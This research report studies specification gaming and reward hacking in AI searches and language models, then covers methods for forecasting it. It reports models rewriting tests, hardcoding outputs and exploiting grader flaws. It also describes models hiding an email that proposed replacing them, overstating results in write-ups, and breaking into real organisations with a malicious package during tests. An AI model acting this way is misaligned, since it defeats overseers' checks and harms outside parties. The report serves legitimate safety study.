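Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for withholding information, which helps explain why hints worked so well for AlphaEvolve. They assume that the probability of an idea is proportional to e^(λa), where a is how strongly the task suggests the idea and λ increases with the amount of information the model is given. Suppose there are two possible ideas, an obvious one with a = 2 and a remote one with a = 0. If λ is 0.5, the model produces the remote idea 27 percent of the time and will almost certainly produce it at least once in ten attempts. If λ is 2, it does so less than 2 percent of the time, and ten attempts will probably miss the idea.

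More information therefore helps if the obvious idea is the better one, and hurts if the remote idea is, which is the case the argument assumes. The Nikodym hint was also unusual, because it raised the target without suggesting a familiar way to reach it.

### When the model can read the grader

In reinforcement learning with a hidden grader, two copies of a model give the same first answers even if their graders reward different things. If the copies can read their graders, their answers may differ before either has received a score. For example, one copy might find that its grading code checks only the length of a report, while the other finds that its grading code checks for three references.

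Sober's definition of directed mutation then applies with very little change. Variation is directed towards an answer y if

P(y | grader 1) > P(y | grader 2), because R₁(y) > R₂(y)

P is the probability that the model proposes the answer, and R is the reward that each grader would give it. The graders' preferences cause the difference through what the model reads. This meets the strict definition that genetic mutations do not meet, and researchers can test the causal claim by changing the grader and rerunning the model.

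Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran several tests of this kind. In one, a model acted as a customer service agent and had to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer could rate it. The researchers compared how often it left out the link for friendly and hostile customers. In another, the model sorted a user's emails, one of which recommended replacing either the user's Slack assistant or the model itself. If the model hid the email more often when the email recommended replacing the model, its own evaluation had probably influenced its choice. The first test is less conclusive, since a tactful human might also avoid asking a hostile customer for a rating.

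METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of its attempts at another set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the scoring code in most of the research tasks. The two sets differed in other ways too, so visibility may not explain the whole gap.

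Earlier training also affects how a model responds to a grader it can read. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others. Before this training, some of the models had trouble making any progress on the more complicated tasks, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. But the results suggest that past rewards can give a model a general habit of looking for what will score well, which it then applies to new graders.

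Longer reasoning had a smaller and less consistent effect. All the models the researchers tested at both settings gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, though the difference was within the margin of error for half of them. Two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it. Some gaming evidently takes no planning, and extra reasoning can also give a model time to reconsider.

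### Gaming a score while knowing what people want

A model that reads the grader usually reads the user's request too, so it may know that the two conflict. The models METR tested often did know, and when METR asked them about their behaviour, they recognised that it went against what users wanted.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues asked models to win against a strong chess program. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in noughts and crosses. Models told not to lose also frequently left the game.

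These experiments don't fully establish that the models were ignoring the users' wishes, because an instruction to win doesn't explicitly rule out tampering, though most people would assume it isn't allowed. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided much of this ambiguity. They changed some of the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the answer to a problem was 2 while a test required 3. They told models to follow the instructions, so a program that passed every test must have violated those instructions.

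OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of these impossible tasks, which involved changes to large pieces of software, but only 2.9 percent of a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models changed the tests, although the instructions prohibited this. Others instead wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference to how often the models cheated. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent of the time under a strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from more than 85 percent to 33 percent. One of the loose prompts asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so passing them was arguably a reasonable choice. GPT-5's behavior on one set of larger software tasks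 is harder to excuse, because it cheated 54 percent of the time even under the strict prompt.

Zhong and colleagues changed the tests and the wording separately, and so came close to measuring coupling to the score and coupling to the intention in the same model. A wrong test could lead GPT-5 to depart from the instructions, but a clearer statement of what people wanted could get it to follow them again. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't be corrected this way, because an intention that the loss leaves out has no effect on the search.

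They also changed what the models could see and do. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it made the models worse at ordinary tasks. A model that can't see a wrong test is also unlikely to pass it by accident, so the drop in cheating doesn't show that hiding tests makes models more inclined to follow instructions. Letting models ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Feedback that helps a model correct its mistakes can also help it find a way round the task. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on normal tasks from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33 to 38 percent.

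### Loopholes that nobody knew about

Specification gaming doesn't require awareness of wrongdoing. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem. One cause was a checker that tested a condition only at certain points, although the condition was supposed to hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker looks only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

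f(x) = 0.5 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.5 at every one of those points and passes. But halfway between them it is −0.5. A model could notice the gaps and exploit them deliberately. It could also write an honest search program that tried millions of functions and kept whichever scored best, and the program might find the flaw by chance. The final answer would be the same, but in the second case neither the developers nor the model would have foreseen it.

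Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve therefore have to design the score carefully. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as one of the jobs left to people. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Finding out what a score should include can take much longer than writing it down.

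A search can also exploit a score that contains no obvious mistake. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. For a sample of the programming contest problems, they rescored the programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted the public tests on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones.

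Graders can also reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automatic checks for a set of software tasks. At least 24 made the checks reject good work, and two made them accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Developers who see a strange result therefore need to check the grader before deciding that the model has failed or cheated.

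### Familiar ideas and new results

Most results of these searches are fairly close to what people already know. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at constructions that were within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had yet spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. In one four-dimensional problem, its solution matched a published one almost everywhere, although the researchers hadn't given it the paper.

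Pelleriti and colleagues found that the most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical settings. Changes to the structure of a program were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. This fits Simonton's account, which predicts that a blind search will return to abandoned ideas, but a well-informed search with a poor record of its failures would also return to them.

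The research group Epoch AI found similar limits in two studies from late 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

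In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. AlphaEvolve makes it harder for a model to stop at a first attempt, because it keeps prompting the model for improvements even when the model would otherwise stop.

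But models have also produced results that specialists did not expect. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers thought the true value was 2. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the best known value slightly by having AlphaEvolve rewrite an existing optimisation program. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI published a much faster method in October, which outside researchers have since re-proved, and in November released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means about a billion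 operations, compared with about three billion for 2.37 and a hundred million for 2.

A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have kept looking for a way to reach 2. So the proof shows that AI searches can go well beyond familiar answers, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check each step exactly. A new training method is harder to check, because each experiment is expensive and its result is noisy.

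The two kinds of evidence also come from different samples. Epoch AI set out to measure how well models do on particular tasks and reported their failures, while a proof like this one attracts attention because it succeeded. Models can be unreliable at producing new ideas on any particular problem and still produce some remarkable ones across many attempts.

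## Past unintended solutions, and who could have foreseen them

A well-directed search can still be hard to predict. Suppose a taxi driver knows a back street that avoids the evening traffic, and the passenger is new to the city and doesn't know the street exists. In Simonton's terms, the driver's foreknowledge (v) that the back street will work is close to 1, and the passenger's is close to 0. Simonton defined v only for the person who has the idea. This report extends the definition by giving the developer a separate v, for what they know about a candidate before the search tries it.

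Better guidance raises the searcher's v, but it makes failures more foreseeable only if the developer learns the same facts. In the experiment where Claude read the grading code and made up a summary, v was high for both Claude and the researchers, because the researchers had planted the loophole themselves. If they had left it there by accident, Claude's search would have been just as well guided, but the result would probably have surprised them.

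Developers can also expect a kind of solution without expecting the particular one. A taxi passenger who knows that the fare depends on distance may suspect that the driver will take a detour without knowing which streets. If a test has 20 possible loopholes, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of turning up in training, the chance that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. A developer could then reasonably expect some loophole to turn up while thinking each particular one very unlikely.

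### Predicting the win without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a mind with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky later turned this difficulty into a rule, which *Vinge law* states as the claim that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. An author would have to be as smart as the character to know what the character would think.

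*Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves, but they still knew it would try to win.

Predicting a program's moves is different from predicting whether it will win. Suppose you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you expect the same moves from both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose it. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, you have probably overlooked something good about it, whereas a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

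For an AI system in training, a high score is the equivalent of winning. Developers can often predict that a stronger search will score better without knowing how it will do so, but this is reassuring only if the score reflects what they want. If a search that is good at raising its score does something strange, that may also be a sign that the score rewards something the developers overlooked.

This unpredictability has limits. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so a stronger player can't surprise them with a better one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over.

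Even that kind of confidence can be misplaced. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an unlimited board. One program, trained by simulated evolution, could only choose squares, yet it won many games by making its opponents crash. It chose a square extremely far away, and they ran out of memory trying to expand their record of the board to include it.

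### Falling creatures and deleted answers

The Texas program comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use mutation and selection to evolve programs, robots and simulated animals. These searches are blind in the biologist's sense.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped to see limbs or snake-like movements. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

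A short calculation shows why falling worked. If a straight pole 20 metres tall topples without its foot slipping, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, an average of 1 metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller pole has a higher average speed. Sims could have worked this out beforehand, but only if he had thought of falling as a way to travel.

In 2008 Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some grew a long pole with a heavy head, kicked off and turned upside down, which lifted the foot of the pole high into the air. Krcah could have learned from Sims's experience and from the towers that tall bodies might cause trouble, but his second score still had a loophole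 for them.

The second case is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by mutating its code and keeping versions that pass more tests. In one set of experiments, the tests compared each version's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores although they were still clearly broken. One version had deleted the answer files, and the tests gave full marks to every version when the files were missing, so most of the versions with perfect scores had not deleted anything themselves.

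Anyone who read the test code and asked what would happen without the answer files could have predicted the perfect scores, but it was hard to think of that question. As Lehman and colleagues point out, people write such tests with human programmers in mind, who would know that deleting the answers doesn't repair the program.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned 1 point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 percent of each game, and neither team earned points for touching the objects.

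The players first learned to chase and run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them in place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of this surprised the researchers, who suspected that the program would produce no more new strategies.

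After about 380 million games, the seekers started "box surfing". They pushed a box next to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode the box to the hiders' fort. This worked because a player could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and if it was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their fort.

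The researchers had written the movement rule, so they had all the information they needed to predict box surfing, but they hadn't worked out this consequence. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't known the environment supported some of the strategies, but said that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. So the team knew this general type of strategy well, and 25 years earlier Sims had reported creatures that exploited faulty physics. Yet a developer who watched the training closely would have seen no sign of box surfing for about 270 million games after the previous new strategy appeared.

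Whether box surfing was a failure is debatable. The seekers did find the hiders, and the researchers were pleased to see an unexpected use of tools. If they had wanted to study realistic movement, box surfing would have been a fault in the experiment.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The system checked whether each kernel gave the right answer, measured its speed, and used the results to guide further attempts. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

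Some of these results were false. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user noticed the problem after examining some of the kernels. Sakana then acknowledged in a statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

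A few months later, *Kevin* (2025), a paper on another kernel-writing project, explained what may be the same flaw. KernelBench, a popular set of kernel-writing tasks, ran the reference program first, which left the correct answer in memory that the kernel under test could reuse. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer would pass because the rest was already there. The project fixed this by running the kernel under test first.

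GenProg was a fairly close precedent. In both cases, the candidate program could reach the correct answer that the test relied on. GenProg's program deleted that answer, and the kernel inherited it through the chip's memory. Someone who knew about GenProg might have asked whether a kernel could access the reference answer, but would still have needed to know how the chip's memory worked to see how it could happen this way.

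The published accounts of Sakana's kernels don't establish whether the language models exploited the grader knowingly. A model trying to write a faster kernel could have written an incomplete one by mistake. If the leftover memory made it pass, it would have looked very fast because it did less work, and selection would have kept it. METR's tests later in 2025 suggested that language models can also exploit a grader knowingly.

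Sakana's researchers later examined KernelBench more carefully in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of their system made kernels 3.13 times faster on average, but only 1.49 times faster once they excluded the flawed tasks. One flawed task involved multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. This only requires scaling each row of the other matrix, but the reference program used ordinary matrix multiplication. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while scaling the rows takes a million. A kernel that scaled the rows was 51 times faster than the reference. The shortcut was mathematically valid, so the flaw was in the benchmark's use of such a slow program as the baseline.

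Developers can now predict the types of kernel exploit well, but the exact routes much less well. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) divides the exploits into named types, such as calculating with less precision than the task requires, tampering with the timer, and saving a correct answer to replay during the speed test. *CANN Bench*'s (2026) specification includes defences against the expected tricks. But *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) still found six confirmed hacks after correcting the baseline and adding hidden tests.

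NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have had chances to learn reward-hacking strategies during training. If so, a better catalogue of past reward hacks won't necessarily help developers catch up with the models.

### Claude models outside the test

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and in August it found a fourth among runs that the first review had missed. In each test, a model had to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag, by any method. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open.

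The search here took place within the task. Anthropic describes runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours in which a single model chose actions, saw the results and tried again. Claude Mythos 5 first looked for a way to pay for a phone number to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

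Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a copy. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

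The people running the tests thought the network was closed, but the models received evidence that it was open. A model could therefore have information that an attack on an outside system was possible when its developers believed it wasn't. In no earlier case is it as clear that the searcher had relevant information the developers lacked.

Mythos 5 had evidence that it was acting on a real system, but it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Stronger hints that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

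Anthropic says its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its limits. But it had already seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, an earlier model had searched for user credentials through low-level access to running processes. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took severely harmful actions in most runs. Testing could therefore have revealed the behaviour in advance if someone had thought to create the situation.

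These incidents fit the definition of specification gaming less well than the others. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and breaking into an outside company wouldn't necessarily have produced the flag. The closest precedent may be a 2002 experiment in which researchers tried to evolve a circuit that would oscillate. The circuit instead worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. As in these incidents, the experiment was less isolated than its designers had assumed. The precedent would be a good reason to check the network connection, but nobody could have predicted a malicious software package from it.

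### How often later cases repeat earlier ones

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's public list, has 62 entries dated from 1983 to 2021. Seventeen of the incidents happened before 2010, dating the Texas competition to 1997, when it took place. The table sorts the other 45 by whether they resemble one of those 17. The categories and counts are this report's own, and other readers would sort some entries differently.

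| Type | Example before 2010 | Later example | Later entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the score or rules too literally | Soccer robot vibrates against the ball to collect rewards for touching it (1999) | Program pauses Tetris forever to avoid losing (2013) | 17 |
| Exploiting a fault in a game or simulator | Swimming creatures twitch to gain speed from calculation errors (1994) | Running robot causes a numerical overflow (2021) | 15 |
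| Using information nobody meant to provide | Circuit picks up signals from nearby computers (2002) | Program identifies images by where they are on the hard drive (2013) | 3 |
| Interfering with the scoring | Program adds its name to other authors' valuable work (1984) | GenProg deletes the answer files (2013) | 1 |
| Exploiting errors in a learned simulator | Only loosely similar to faults in ordinary simulators | Game player moves so that monsters never fire (2018) | 2 |
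| Fooling a trained or human judge | None | Robot hand moves in front of an object and appears to grasp it (2017) | 6 |
| Following a reward that a coding error reversed | None | Language model produces obscene text (2019) | 1 |

By this count, 36 of the 45 later cases, or 80 percent, belong to a type that was already on record. Most of the other nine involve a newer method of scoring, in which developers trained a judge from examples or human ratings. The early entries contain no failures of this type, probably because few people were training systems that way.

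The 80 percent figure depends heavily on how broad the types are. A type as broad as "scores well without doing what the designers intended" would cover all 62 entries but give developers no specific warning. Very narrow types would make nearly every case look new. The person who chose the types had already seen the later cases, which also raises the figure.

A few unintended solutions resembled earlier ones closely enough that the earlier ones could have been useful warnings. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. Anyone who remembered the cyclist could have asked whether the CoastRunners boat might circle too. In 2018, David Ha let a reinforcement-learning program redesign its own body, and it gave itself extremely long legs so that it could fall forward and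 reach the goal. Sims had seen much the same solution 24 years earlier from a different kind of search.

### Two biases in the evidence

All these stories seem more predictable once we know how they end, a hindsight bias that Lehman and colleagues warn readers about. For example, the pole calculation takes a minute when we know that the creatures fell over, but Sims would have had to think of falling among the countless other things that blocks and joints might do.

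Selective reporting, on the other hand, makes unintended solutions look harder to foresee than they are. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Krakovna also relied on earlier lists and public submissions, and according to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she was looking for clear hacks and not just poor solutions. People are more likely to pass on a story about a surprising result, such as a somersaulting tower, than one about a loophole that a developer noticed and quickly closed. Failures that developers predicted will therefore mostly be missing from these collections.

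Experience seems to help. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although even they sometimes get comical results when they start working with a new simulation. In kernel writing, evaluators likewise learned the common tricks but still missed some.

### Whether more directed searches fail more predictably

We can't tell from the record whether more directed searches have produced more foreseeable failures. None of the collections records how many searches produced no unintended solution, or how many unintended solutions the developers had expected. Krakovna's copied list has no language-model agents, so it can't be used to compare them with blind evolution. The recent cases come mostly from company investigations and benchmark audits, where people look for every failure they can find instead of collecting the best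 stories.

The searches also differ in many ways besides how well directed they are. A language model with internet access can do far more things than a tower of simulated blocks, and its developers have decades of earlier mistakes to learn from. The wider range of actions might make its failures more surprising, and the developers' experience might make them less so, regardless of how well directed the search is.

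In all five cases, the developers had overlooked mainly a fact about the task or the test. Sims's score counted falling as travel, GenProg's test gave full marks when the answers were missing, and players in hide-and-seek could push themselves while standing on a box. Sakana's checker had a memory flaw, and Anthropic's network was open. A better understanding of mutation, policy gradients or language models wouldn't have revealed these facts, though it might have helped someone judge how likely the search was to exploit them.

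To compare blind and directed search fairly, researchers would ask developers to write down which unintended solutions they expect, then run both searches on the same task with the same scoring function. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them. That would at least provide a rate, but the researchers would be reporting their surprise after seeing the results.

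## How well unintended strategies can be forecast before and during training

Developers can try to predict four things about specification gaming, each harder than the one before. The table shows what each forecast might have looked like for the CoastRunners boat.

| Forecast | Example for CoastRunners |
|---|---|
| Gaming will occur | The program will find some way to earn points without racing |
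| What kind | It will keep hitting targets instead of finishing the course |
| How often | It will do this in nearly every game by the end of training |
| By which exact route | It will circle in one lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets as they reappear |

A forecast that some gaming will occur is now usually right, but a developer can't use it to decide what to fix. Records of past cases help predict what kind of gaming will occur, since most of the later cases on Krakovna's list resembled earlier ones. Most newer methods try to predict how often a model will game its score in a way the developer has already thought of.

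### Sampling the model before training

The most direct method is to test the grader before training. A developer samples the base model many times on each training problem, scores the answers with the planned grader, and checks the high-scoring ones more strictly.

Suppose a developer collects 20,000 programs this way, and 5,000 pass the planned tests. Of those, 60 fail a second, hidden set of tests. The developer reads all 60 and finds that 50 contain honest mistakes, while 10 have the expected outputs copied into the code. Hardcoding therefore starts at about 1 program in 2,000. The developer now knows one kind of gaming to expect and can repair the tests before training rewards it.

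A trick that doesn't appear in a sample of answers can still appear during training. If none of n answers contains the trick, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean answers rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A sample of that size would miss the hardcoding in this example about 22 percent of the time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs with an average of about 59,000 answers each. A run of that length would contain the hardcoding about 30 times even if training never made it more likely.

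Sampling also misses strategies that form only during training, like the combined steps in the letter-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues.

Even when sampling a model before training reveals a trick, how often the trick appears is a poor guide to when it will become common. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own version that always passed. In the other, the prompt showed some of the tests, so a model could hardcode the expected outputs. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's solutions used the loophole. Some models that used it more often before training took much longer to reach that point.

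In the version with visible tests, many early programs were wrong but happened to pass the examples. Clear hardcoding was much rarer, yet it eventually took over. One program, which was supposed to count the ways to colour a grid, returned 3 for a 1 × 1 grid, 6 for a 1 × 2 grid, 580,986 for a 5 × 5 grid, and 0 for almost everything else. Hardcoding probably spread because it works on any problem with visible tests, while a lucky mistake helps on only one. A developer who looked only for the most common flaw in the base model's answers would not have predicted hardcoding.

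### Extrapolating from a small test

A model may behave well on 1,000 test requests and still misbehave when it receives a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that risk from the small test. Their method relies on the small chance that a request can produce a harmful answer even if the model nearly always refuses it, which they call the elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling the same request repeatedly or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.

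They then rank the requests by this probability. In a test of 1,000, the riskiest is roughly a 1-in-1,000 request, and the tenth riskiest is roughly a 1-in-100 request. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the riskiest requests should approximately follow

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is the elicitation probability of a 1-in-n request. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten riskiest requests in the test, then extend the line to the rarer requests that a larger deployment would include.

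Two points are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 for a 1-in-100 request and 1 in 1,000 for a 1-in-1,000 request. With natural logarithms, a is then about −8.0 and b about −22.4.

| Rarity of the request | Elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
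| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the four probabilities are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10^(−2.25) and 10^(−1.69), and each exponent is three-quarters of the one before. If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. But the riskiest of 100,000 requests would produce a harmful answer about 2 percent of the time.

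Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the riskiest one among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000. The average error across all settings was about a factor of 50, so some errors must have been much larger than that. If the 2 percent forecast above were off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.2 percent or as high as 20 percent.

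Jones and colleagues' method still underestimated the risk less often than fitting a bell curve to all the requests did, 34 percent of the time compared with 72 percent. It also predicted fairly well which instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Its average error there was 5 percentage points, but this rose to 14 when nothing in the small test had made the model favour the bad option.

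For specification gaming, the method can help predict how often a finished model will use a known trick. The developer first has to define the trick so that a program can recognise it. The test requests also have to resemble the real ones, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when they differ. More importantly, the model has to stay the same, but reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that the method measures.

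Measuring very small probabilities by plain sampling takes a very large number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling, in which researchers steer the model towards harmful answers, sample from it, and then correct for the steering. Suppose the steered model gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, and each of those answers is 100,000 times less likely in the original model. The original model's rate is then about 1 in a million, which researchers can estimate without taking millions of samples.

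Developers could also search directly for the worst behaviour by rewriting prompts or fine-tuning the model until it misbehaves. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss common ones if developers search in the wrong place.

### Predicting when training will go wrong

Two 2022 studies give very different impressions of how predictable training is. In one, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI studied what happens when a language model optimises too hard against an imperfect grader. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and used the smaller models as graders. At first, the language model's scores from both the large and smaller models improved. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model levelled off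 and then fell.

The fall was smooth enough to describe with a formula. When the researchers chose the best of several answers according to the imitation, the stand-in's score followed

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the imitation. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It is back to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million.

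A developer can use a curve like this to estimate how much optimisation is too much and how large the resulting problem will be, but not what kind of bad answers to expect.

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found that strategies can also change suddenly as reinforcement learning programs become more capable. They trained programs of different abilities on flawed rewards. In one task, the program controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a highway, and they rewarded it for the average speed of all the cars instead of for short journey times. Smaller networks let the cars merge. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road, so the highway traffic went faster.

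Stopping some of the cars scored well because it raised the average speed. If all ten cars slow to 70 kilometres per hour to merge, the average is 70. If two stop and the other eight drive at 100, the average is 80, even though two cars never arrive. True performance fell sharply once the program was capable enough to find this strategy, so someone who had studied only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of it.

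The two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues averaged over many answers, which probably exploited the grader in many small ways. Pan and colleagues had cases where a single new strategy sharply changed the outcome. We should expect smooth curves when many small exploits are averaged together and jumps when one new strategy can change the outcome, but it's hard to know beforehand which applies to a training run.

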